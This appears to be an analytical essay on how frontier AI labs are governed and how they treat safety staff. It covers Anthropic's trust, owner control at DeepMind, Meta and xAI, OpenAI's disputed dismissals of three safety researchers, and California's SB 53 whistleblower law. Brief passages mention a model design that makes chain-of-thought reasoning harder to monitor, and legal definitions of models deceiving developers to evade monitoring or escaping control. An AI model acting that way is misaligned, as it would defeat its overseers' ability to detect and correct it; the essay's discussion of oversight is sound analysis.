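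Money would matter less than it did at OpenAI, at least at first. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a simultaneous private share sale, so no single investor could leave it short of cash that week. But Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, which it depends on other companies to supply. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to buy it, and bought about $1 billion of stock. Google bought about $10 billion of stock, and Anthropic can ask it for another $10 billion in financing. Google also runs its own frontier lab, so it could hire Anthropic's researchers if they wanted to leave together, as Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's.

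The listing also wouldn't solve the problem that hurt OpenAI's directors most, which was their vagueness about why they had fired the chief executive. A listed American company has to announce a chief executive's departure within four business days, but it doesn't have to give the reasons. The directors chosen by the trustees could be just as vague, and the share price would fall while people guessed at the reasons.

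The trust would be harder to get rid of than OpenAI's old board, but it probably would not have kept Altman out against the wishes of his staff. Its trustees have a better chance of restraining an executive slowly, by choosing directors who ask for bad news and are willing to delay a model. Anthropic's critics also suggest that Dario Amodei tell his staff now, while nobody is trying to remove him, that he would not campaign against his removal and that they should not try to undermine it.

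## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI under a controlling owner

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no body comparable to Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation, which can elect directors whom the founders or investors might not have chosen. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes between them. Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. Zuckerberg and Musk also run their companies, so a director who distrusts either of them has nobody higher to appeal to.

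### DeepMind's attempts at independence

DeepMind's founders tried to deal with this problem before selling the company to Google in 2014. In the year before the sale, the two sides signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to 9to5Google, which drew on reporting in the magazine *1843*, the agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

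On paper, this went further than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has today. But DeepMind never revealed who sat on the board, though all three founders were rumoured to. The board's special power would have taken effect only once somebody decided that a system counted as AGI.

DeepMind's managers evidently didn't think the agreement was enough, because they spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* quotes a Wall Street Journal report from May 2021 that Google had called off the talks. Oversight of DeepMind's work went to Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives, according to a Verge article reproduced by techyes. DeepMind's spokesperson said the lab still had "operational autonomy". In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research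 groups, to form Google DeepMind.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs DeepMind, now doubts that a governance board would have helped. He thinks one "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and prefers mutual trust and a seat at the table. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at the lab, quotes him in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). OpenAI's board in 2023 is some evidence for Hassabis's view. Turner replies that an executive at the table faces the same crunch, and also has equity, friendships and a self-image to protect. He adds that Hassabis adopted this view only after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused him the board.

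### Who can stop a Gemini release

Google DeepMind has two internal safety councils. Senior executives of the lab chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and products against Google's AI principles and advises the teams working on them. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, works with that council on extreme risks from future systems.

Both councils have some power over releases. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it would make a model with certain dangerous capabilities generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate, and it named the two councils as examples. A council could therefore hold back one of these models under company policy, but it can only advise on most other work. The councils' leaders also report, directly or indirectly,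 to Hassabis, who reports to Pichai, and Google can change the framework whenever it likes. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, consists of directors, and an agreement with a state attorney general backs its powers.

Google's internal reviews sometimes stop projects. On February 11, 2026, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, even though its entry had advanced. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that an internal ethics review came before the withdrawal. Google officially attributed the decision to resources.

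An ethics council can review a customer's use of Google's AI only if Google knows what the customer plans to do. In April 2026 Google signed a classified contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are only advisory, and the government can ask for changes to safety settings, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Turner wrote on X that "Google affirms it can't veto usage" (Fortune, 2026).

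### Votes at Meta

Meta's Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each. Its Class B shares carry ten, and Zuckerberg owns nearly all of them.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, and the founder owns 150 Class B shares that carry ten votes each. The other 850 shares carry one vote each, so the founder has 1,500 votes and everyone else has 850. With 15% of the shares, the founder has 64% of the votes and can keep the current board even if every other shareholder wants a new one. Zuckerberg is in a similar position at Meta, with roughly 13% of the shares and 61% of the votes.

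Meta's directors keep the ordinary legal powers of a board. They could vote to delay a model or dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could use his votes to replace them and reverse the decision. In practice they can question him, insist on seeing test results, put their objections in the minutes and, if he ignores them, resign. If several directors resigned at once over safety, he would find it hard to explain, but the remaining board would be friendlier to him.

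In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta gave "a leadership team" the decision to approve a model for release or ask for more tests. This published safety policy does not give the directors a veto either.

Minority shareholders can still sue. In July 2025 Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors and officers settled a case in which shareholders had sought $8 billion over the company's privacy failures. The plaintiffs could bring the claim because those failures had led to large fines and other costs for Meta. Shareholders would have a much weaker case if a model harmed only people outside the company.

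This kind of control has some merit, because impatient investors could not remove Zuckerberg if he held back a model for a year. The directors of a widely held company might lose their seats for the same decision. But Meta's caution then depends on his beliefs about the model, and nobody else can correct him if he is wrong.

### xAI and Devin Kim's lawsuit

Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI. It began as a Nevada benefit corporation, which meant its directors had to consider the public as well as shareholders. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its mission, and a jury rejected his case in May 2026. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so xAI's directors now answer to a parent company that Musk also runs.

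Losing its benefit corporation status probably changed little at xAI from day to day, since employees and the public could not have enforced it. But Musk had committed xAI to a public purpose when he founded it, and the company could drop that commitment without negotiating terms with a regulator, whereas OpenAI negotiated with two attorneys general.

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 as an early employee and within months had a leadership position. He worked on post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a finished model behaves. On June 9, 2026, he sued xAI and SpaceX, saying he had repeatedly warned that Grok, xAI's chatbot, lacked safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and help with weapons. According to his account in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, his supervisor, the co-founder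 Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's directives to test for safety and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. Kim says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety.

Kim accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. A law firm's marketing page, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, links the case to section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects employees who report, even if only internally, what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. Kim therefore has to connect his warnings to illegal conduct. He argues in his complaint that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". These include breaches of laws on internet regulation, consumer protection, unfair business practices, and weapons and explosives,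 according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. California's SB 53, which covers reports of catastrophic danger, would have suited him better, but it took effect only in January 2026.

He also says the dismissal cost him equity. He wants compensation, punitive damages and a court declaration that the companies broke the law.

Neither xAI nor SpaceX responded immediately when Reuters asked for comment, and neither appears to have given a detailed public answer since. The case is before the Superior Court in Santa Clara County, which does not appear to have ruled on Kim's claims.

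The timing of the dismissal is suggestive, but so far only Kim has given an account of it. xAI may say that Ba had already decided to dismiss him for some other reason, and Kim will need internal messages to show otherwise. He sued three days before SpaceX planned to list its shares, when bad publicity could hurt the company most. Suing then made tactical sense, but it is little evidence of whether he is right. Grok's record helps him a bit more, because he mentions in his complaint that it had compared itself to Hitler, which at least shows that his worry about hateful output was reasonable.

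If Kim's account is correct, Ba, not Musk, rejected Kim's warnings and fired him days before he could present them to the company's leaders himself. A controlling owner can order a safety test in a single message but may never learn that a manager has ignored the order.

### What staff can do

Turner tried nearly every internal route at Google in early 2026. He first objected to the company's work for immigration authorities, then tried to stop the Pentagon contract. He emailed Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud, but none replied. He also posted in internal channels and collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean had publicly pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner thought Pichai could not risk losing him.

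Turner also used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a seven-seat review body. To make it easy to accept, he limited the body to giving advice and delaying a contract by at most ten days, and he gave Google Cloud two of the seats. Any decision by executives to override its advice would appear in a yearly report to AI staff. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy people evaluate the proposal. One of them passed him on to junior colleagues, who said an answer would take months. In late April more than 580 employees wrote to Pichai urging him to refuse classified military work, and Google signed the contract a day later.

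Turner resigned. René Mayrhofer, a Google director, followed in June, saying of the Pentagon deal that "none of this" was "being debated or communicated within the company" (Business Today, 2026). Dean left in August, though he is not known to have left because of the contract.

In 2018, by contrast, staff protests led Google to drop a military contract. The 2026 campaign may have slowed the company. Dean and several other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk for refusing similar terms. Turner quotes a New York Times report that the signatures made some officials more hesitant to rely on Google. The drone withdrawal is weaker evidence of staff influence because it came before most of this pressure.

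The clearest recent case of pressure working concerns employment contracts. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher, resigned because she thought its military contracts did not require enough human oversight of lethal decisions. She then published a clause in the lab's employment contracts that bars researchers from criticising the lab for life. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that after her campaign Google was looking at amending these agreements retroactively, but had not finished doing so by December 1. If Google does amend them, Liguori will have achieved more by resigning and publishing the clause than several hundred researchers did by signing a letter.

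#### The London union drive

DeepMind's British staff are also trying to form a union. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that in spring 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at the lab backed a request for recognition. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that Google declined the request on May 20 but agreed to mediated talks.

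Staff felt that the company had not taken them seriously in the talks, and on November 12 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 people would qualify for membership, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. Google says it has acted in good faith and respects employees' right to decide. It would be legally required to respect the ballot result.

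DeepMind's staff want to be able to refuse work on projects they consider unethical, but Google argues that a recognised union may bargain only over matters such as pay, hours and holiday. If Google is right, the union could win the ballot and still have no legal right to negotiate over a military contract or a model's release. It would have informal influence, because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and Liguori thinks the labs could not withstand a strike.

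Staff at Meta and xAI can complain, petition, organise, sue or resign too, but they start from a weaker position. Steinhorn reports growing interest in unions at Meta, though mostly because of layoffs, job insecurity and workplace surveillance. Petitioners there would have to persuade Zuckerberg himself. At xAI, Kim complained internally for months and sued only after losing his job. The lawsuit may win him damages, but it cannot change how xAI trained the models he was worried about.

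### What a listed parent adds

Large listed companies have controls that OpenAI lacked in 2023. US rules require even a company with a controlling shareholder to have an audit committee of independent directors. The committee must give employees a confidential, anonymous way to complain about accounting or auditing. Executives risk prosecution if they lie to investors, and Alphabet and Meta have long-established legal and compliance departments. Alphabet's directors would probably not learn of a product as important as ChatGPT from Twitter, as OpenAI's board reportedly did.

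A stock market listing also reduces the financial cost of resigning, because a researcher who leaves Alphabet or Meta can sell vested shares without waiting for a tender offer.

However, these controls mostly protect investors, and a safety failure at an AI lab may be too small to matter to a giant parent's investors. If a model caused $200 million of losses, a parent that earns $100 billion a year would lose 0.2% of its annual profit and might not have to report the loss separately to shareholders. An independent lab with $1 billion in the bank would lose a fifth of its cash. An audit committee would also have no obvious reason to hear from an engineer who thinks a chatbot gives too much help with weapons, unless the company had misled investors about the problem.

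Compliance departments also work for the company. DeepMind kept its lifelong ban on criticism for years, even though Google is one of the best-advised corporations in the world, and Google began to reconsider the ban only after Liguori made it public.

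## The disputed dismissals of OpenAI safety staff

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI abruptly dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers call this a pretext and say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. By contrast, Sofia Liguori chose to leave Google DeepMind before she criticised it.

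### From a leak inquiry to the dismissals

The dispute began with Astra, the model OpenAI released in September. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Safety staff read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs that a model is planning something harmful. On September 1, The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra that improved its performance but reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI suspected a leak and looked for the source.

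According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. Some of the chats were reportedly set to delete messages after a fixed time.

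Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Someone passing on secrets would want them, but so would anyone who worries about losing a phone. Redwood was also helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission, so some contact with Greenblatt could have been part of the job. The contents of the messages matter most, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed them.

The company had reasons to be nervous. The design of a new model is worth a great deal to competitors, and the dismissals followed the arrest of a Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets.

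The researchers deny that they were The Information's source and say they don't know who was. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the article had undermined their effort to get several labs to agree on limits to designs that nobody can monitor. Korbak had been trying to learn why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, so he probably knew much of what the article disclosed and had reason to worry about it. That made him an obvious leak suspect and internal critic.

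### What each researcher says

Korbak was METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In his account, reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. He says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

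Nobody disputes that sharing information with METR was part of Korbak's job. The disagreement is over whether he shared more than OpenAI had authorised, or shared it in the wrong way. The researchers say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they then stood. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation and led OpenAI's work with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers say in the letter that he kept his managers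 informed, discussed the work with directors and top executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Balesni's account leaves room for honest disagreement about which details were too sensitive to share. Companies can't agree to avoid certain designs without telling each other something about the designs they are considering. Balesni acknowledges sharing material, and he decided, at least in part, what to leave out, but a security officer might have removed more.

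Wang, a program manager on the safety team, helped lead its work on safety cases. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting work. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox with nothing to set them apart, and she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive "within minutes" and asked IT again to remove the access.

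Both sides evidently agree that Wang had access to the inbox, and she admits opening the email. Hers should be the easiest of the three cases to check, because the IT request, the login records and her message to the executive would all have dates. If she opened one email and reported it at once, dismissal was very harsh, but if she read the executive's mail for weeks, OpenAI has a strong case.

### OpenAI's case

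OpenAI said on October 1 that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It later told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

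The company also released a memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff on October 7. The leader praised the three researchers' contributions to AI safety and wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The leader added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

There is a good safety argument for OpenAI's position. A safety team can examine an unreleased model only if the company trusts it with the model's secrets. If OpenAI overlooked leaks by safety researchers because their motives were good, executives would have a reason to show the team less. An employer may also withhold details to protect the privacy of the people it dismissed, and here a full explanation might reveal the design OpenAI was trying to keep secret.

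OpenAI also employs many others who share the opinions the three researchers are known for. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. There is no sign that the company dismissed signatories in general. But an employer that wanted to discourage criticism might need to dismiss only a few prominent people. All three researchers had posted on X in September about safety or the need to slow down.

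OpenAI's public explanation has a serious gap because it doesn't separate the allegations against each of the three. The statement that they broke policies more than once could mean that each person did so repeatedly, or that the company added up single breaches across the group. Likewise, the conduct beyond contact with an evaluator could be Wang's alone, since her case concerned an email account. Korbak says OpenAI mentioned only METR to him.

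TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken and how OpenAI protects employees who raise concerns, and the company didn't answer directly. It may have good reasons not to tell a reporter, but those reasons apply less to Korbak, who already knew the secrets involved. OpenAI could have given each researcher a private letter naming the rule, the date and the conduct, but if Korbak's account is right, it gave him none of these in writing.

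### The letter and its three recommendations

The researchers published their letter on October 8. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors; the Safety Advisory Group, the staff who assess new models; and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that these bodies were responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI, and that the dismissals and OpenAI's handling of them "bear directly on it".

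It made sense to appeal to the directors on the committee rather than to the safety team's own management, because the head of safety had taken part in Korbak's dismissal. The directors could ask to see the investigation file, and none of them works for the chief executive. The researchers, who didn't ask for their jobs back, also wanted to answer rumours, including one about a shared "board-level memo" that, they say, nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them.

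The dismissed staff's first recommendation was that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. It has not done so, and METR is one of the four organisations in its November pilot. They also asked for the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised, but the pilot falls short of that.

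The second recommendation was to keep frontier models monitorable. The researchers quoted "Jakub", evidently OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had said publicly that the ability to read models' reasoning was "fragile" and getting worse. They wanted OpenAI and its competitors to stop pursuing designs that weaken that ability further, for as long as safety depends on it. In a memo, the research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations, and OpenAI said it continued to invest in monitoring. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly accepted the limit on designs, which could mean giving up a technique that makes its models better.

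Finally, they asked OpenAI to support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The memo at least reaffirmed that staff may raise concerns. The terms of the November pilot specify which employees may speak to Apollo Research, one of the assessors. Those terms are clear but stricter than the informal practice the researchers were defending, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published general rules for its staff on such contact.

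Neither the Safety and Security Committee nor the other two bodies had publicly replied to the letter by early December. They may have replied privately or looked into the dismissals. There was no public record of a lawsuit or formal complaint by any of the three.

On October 29, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of November 13, but no reply appears to have become public.

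Casar and his colleagues called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", fired "for sharing information with an outside AI safety group". They meant this as support, but it accepts a claim that the researchers dispute. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company, and describe themselves as employees who were doing their jobs.

The label may not help them legally either. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this didn't make the dismissals right, and withheld judgement until more was known.

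### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI had previously dismissed a safety researcher over contact with outsiders. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning and had also worked on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman five months earlier.

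Aschenbrenner had also written a memo about weaknesses in OpenAI's security, which reached members of the board. The official reason for his dismissal was that he had shared a different document, a set of brainstorming notes, with three outside researchers about six months earlier. He says he removed the confidential information first. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the only confidential passage OpenAI pointed to was a line about "planning for AGI in 2027-2028".

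Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that the security memo was why it fired him instead of warning him. If so, the notes were grounds for punishing him, and the memo made the punishment harsher. thezvi concluded that this would be retaliation against a whistleblower. OpenAI later denied that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had led to his dismissal.

Izmailov's case offers some support for OpenAI. He lost his job at the same time over an alleged leak, and he isn't known to have sent the board a memo, so the company may have been punishing leaks in general. But Silicon UK reported that it was unclear what information the two men were supposed to have leaked, so outsiders can't tell whether their conduct was similar.

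In the other dispute, which did not involve confidential information, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026. She had opposed the planned launch of an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company cited sex discrimination against a male colleague. She denied discriminating against anyone, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

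An employer has to take a discrimination complaint seriously whoever is accused, and a person who is right about a product can still treat a colleague badly. But an employer that wanted to remove a critic might also investigate such a complaint more eagerly than usual. To tell whether the complaint was a pretext, an investigator would need to know who made it and when, what evidence supported it, and how OpenAI had handled similar ones.

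The way the three episodes became public exaggerates the apparent pattern, because reporters write about a lab that dismisses a safety critic but seldom hear about one that dismisses a salesperson for forwarding a confidential file. If OpenAI regularly fires people in all departments for mishandling information, some will be safety researchers. The answer to the House Democrats' question about other dismissals would help show whether it does, especially if it covered employees who had never criticised the company.

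### Telling discipline from retaliation

Safety researchers are unusually exposed to this kind of dispute because they have to discuss sensitive facts with outsiders. Outside evaluators can't evaluate much without confidential information. Talking to another company about unreleased models would plainly be wrong for a payroll clerk, but it was one of Korbak's assigned tasks.

The rules for these conversations are also new, because OpenAI had never invited outsiders to investigate an incident like the Hugging Face attack. When policies change during an investigation, a manager may approve an employee's action on Monday and a security officer may call it a breach on Friday, with both acting honestly. A hostile manager could also exploit the confusion, because almost anyone who did the work would have broken some version of the rules.

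The evidence is also secret. OpenAI can't easily prove that someone leaked a design without describing it, and the researchers can't publish their messages to prove their innocence without risking the kind of breach they deny committing. Neither side can use any messages that Signal has deleted.

Even with all the records, an investigator might find mixed motives. Suppose a company normally gives a written warning to an employee who shares a document without permission. A safety researcher does this, and her manager, who is tired of her objections to a product, fires her. She did break the rule, but the firing was also retaliation, because she would have kept her job if she hadn't objected. Laws differ on which side must prove what in such a case.

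Four kinds of evidence would do most to separate discipline from retaliation:

| Evidence | Would suggest discipline | Would suggest retaliation | Known publicly about the October dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | A clear rule existed before the conduct | Managers wrote or reinterpreted the rule afterwards | OpenAI has not named the rules |
| Timing | The inquiry began with a breach | The inquiry began with criticism of the company | It reportedly began after a press leak, in a month when all three also spoke publicly about safety |
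| Comparable staff | Others who broke the rule also lost their jobs | Others received only a warning | Nothing |
| Independent investigation | Outsiders find the stated ground true and serious | Outsiders find it false, trivial or selectively enforced | No sign of one |

The timing somewhat favours OpenAI, since most companies would investigate the people who knew about a model's design if it leaked. But the timing doesn't explain why the inquiry ended in Wang's dismissal over an email account. The inquiry could have started for a good reason and still become a search for any usable grounds for dismissal.

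The most revealing evidence would probably be how OpenAI treated comparable staff, but only OpenAI has those figures. In a hypothetical case, 30 employees, including six known safety critics, discussed their work with outsiders on an unapproved app. If OpenAI dismissed three of the critics and 12 of the other 24, it treated both groups alike. If it dismissed three of the critics and only two of the others, the rates would be 50% and about 8%, and the company would have to show that the critics had done something worse.

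An independent investigator could study the dismissals without publishing any secrets. The Safety and Security Committee could hire a law firm, give it the phone records and messages, and ask it to publish answers to a few narrow questions, such as which written rule each person broke, whether others had broken it, who made the decision, and whether that person knew of the researcher's criticism. The new board commissioned WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal in much the same way. OpenAI published only a short summary of that review, which left out the incidents in dispute, and a similar summary of the staff dismissals would settle very little.

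On the public evidence, OpenAI may well have had real breaches to punish in at least some of the three cases, and nobody has shown that it invented them. But it has asked its staff and the public to trust its own investigation of people who had been questioning its decisions, without naming any rule they were accused of breaking. The researchers have at least made specific claims that OpenAI's records could disprove.

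### Whether the dismissals have silenced others

The researchers say the dismissals have made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang wrote that staff would conclude they "could be next, without being told why". This is plausible even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for firing Korbak, because researchers who can't tell which conversations got him fired are safest having fewer of them.

The evidence so far is thin, though, and comes mainly from three former employees who have an interest in showing that their dismissal did harm. The complaint also predates the dismissals. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI had a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. If staff were already cautious by then, the October dismissals may have changed less than the researchers fear, or made an existing problem worse.

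OpenAI could check its own records for the effect. If staff had become more afraid, a larger share of internal safety reports would probably arrive anonymously after October 1. Safety researchers might also publish fewer papers with outside co-authors and take longer to answer assessors' questions. A drop in contact with outsiders would be harder to interpret, because staff might simply be following the rules more carefully.

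A survey would measure fear more directly, but frightened employees may not answer honestly, even if the company promises anonymity. Social scientists use list experiments for this problem. An outside organisation would randomly split the staff into two groups and ask each person only how many statements on a list were true of them. One group would see four harmless statements, and the other would see the same four plus "I have kept a safety concern to myself since October." If the first group averaged 2.1 true statements and the second 2.4, about 30% of staff had kept a concern to themselves, and nobody would have had to admit it individually.

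With 100 people in each group, that estimate could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points or more, so the method would detect only a large effect. Some employees also kept concerns to themselves before October, and there may be no earlier survey to compare with. The organisation could run the same survey at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and repeat it at OpenAI every few months. If a far larger share of staff kept quiet at OpenAI than at the other labs, and that share fell after OpenAI published clear rules on outside contact, the researchers' explanation would look much stronger.

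## Whistleblower law in California, the European Union and Congress

Whistleblower law partly determines how much OpenAI's remaining safety staff risk by speaking up. In most American states, it would do little to protect them unless they had reported something illegal.

### Dangers that break no law

Congress has protected whistleblowers one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws for nuclear energy in 1978, the federal government in 1989 and, later, the airlines. Most of the laws for private companies cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. It has covered Anthropic's staff since the company went public in November, but it doesn't protect safety warnings as such.

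Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee if that person had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law, but private employees have no general right of this kind.

Lawmakers can close this gap by directly protecting people who report danger, or by making the dangerous conduct illegal so that ordinary whistleblower law covers reports of it. New York has done the first and the European Union mostly the second. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does some of both.

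### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those incidents include a model injuring someone after its developer has lost control of it, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities plainly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the computers and notices that someone has switched off a model's monitoring may not. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees.

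A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

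This threshold is high. A chatbot that encouraged 200 people to harm themselves in separate conversations would not meet it, because there would be no single incident. Nor would a cyberattack that could cost $300 million at most, and a fall in the company's share price doesn't count as damage. But the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the risk exists. Even if the Hugging Face attack did far less than $1 billion of damage, someone at OpenAI could reasonably have reported that the same weakness might allow a much larger attack.

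Covered employees may also report a breach of SB 53's rules for developers, and they don't have to show that anyone might die. This ground for reporting will probably matter more in practice. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and it may not make materially misleading statements about those risks. If a lab's framework promises a certain test before each release and the lab skips it, the lab has broken the law, and a covered employee can report it.

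Each lab writes its own framework. It must address a list of subjects, including the risks of models used only inside the company, but the lab can promise very little about each. The lab can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

### Where a report goes

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists, outside evaluators, or California's Office of Emergency Services, even though it requires that office to accept incident reports from any member of the public. An employee who reported an incident that way would have to rely on other laws for protection.

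Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

OpenAI's directors had no such channel in 2023, when they learned of senior staff's complaints largely through screenshots that Ilya Sutskever had collected. If an employee now reported that the chief executive had lied about a safety review required by the company's framework, the company would have to show the report to the other directors. But the channel would not cover complaints about an executive's general honesty or management, which made up much of the case against Sam Altman.

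The channel is also slow. If an employee reports a problem on January 5 and the company sends its reports to the board on March 31, the directors would learn of it 12 weeks later, perhaps after the model had gone on sale. SB 53 doesn't require them to act on it. In a small safety team, the details of an anonymous report may also reveal who wrote it.

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) still credits SB 53 with recognising that employees need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights. Developers must display those rights at work or send them to each covered employee once a year.

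The public cannot yet tell how many people have used the law, because employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of these reports every year.

### Proving retaliation in California

An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that a protected report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the punishment, though it need not be the main reason. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Courts don't put a number on that standard, but it requires a probability well above 50%.

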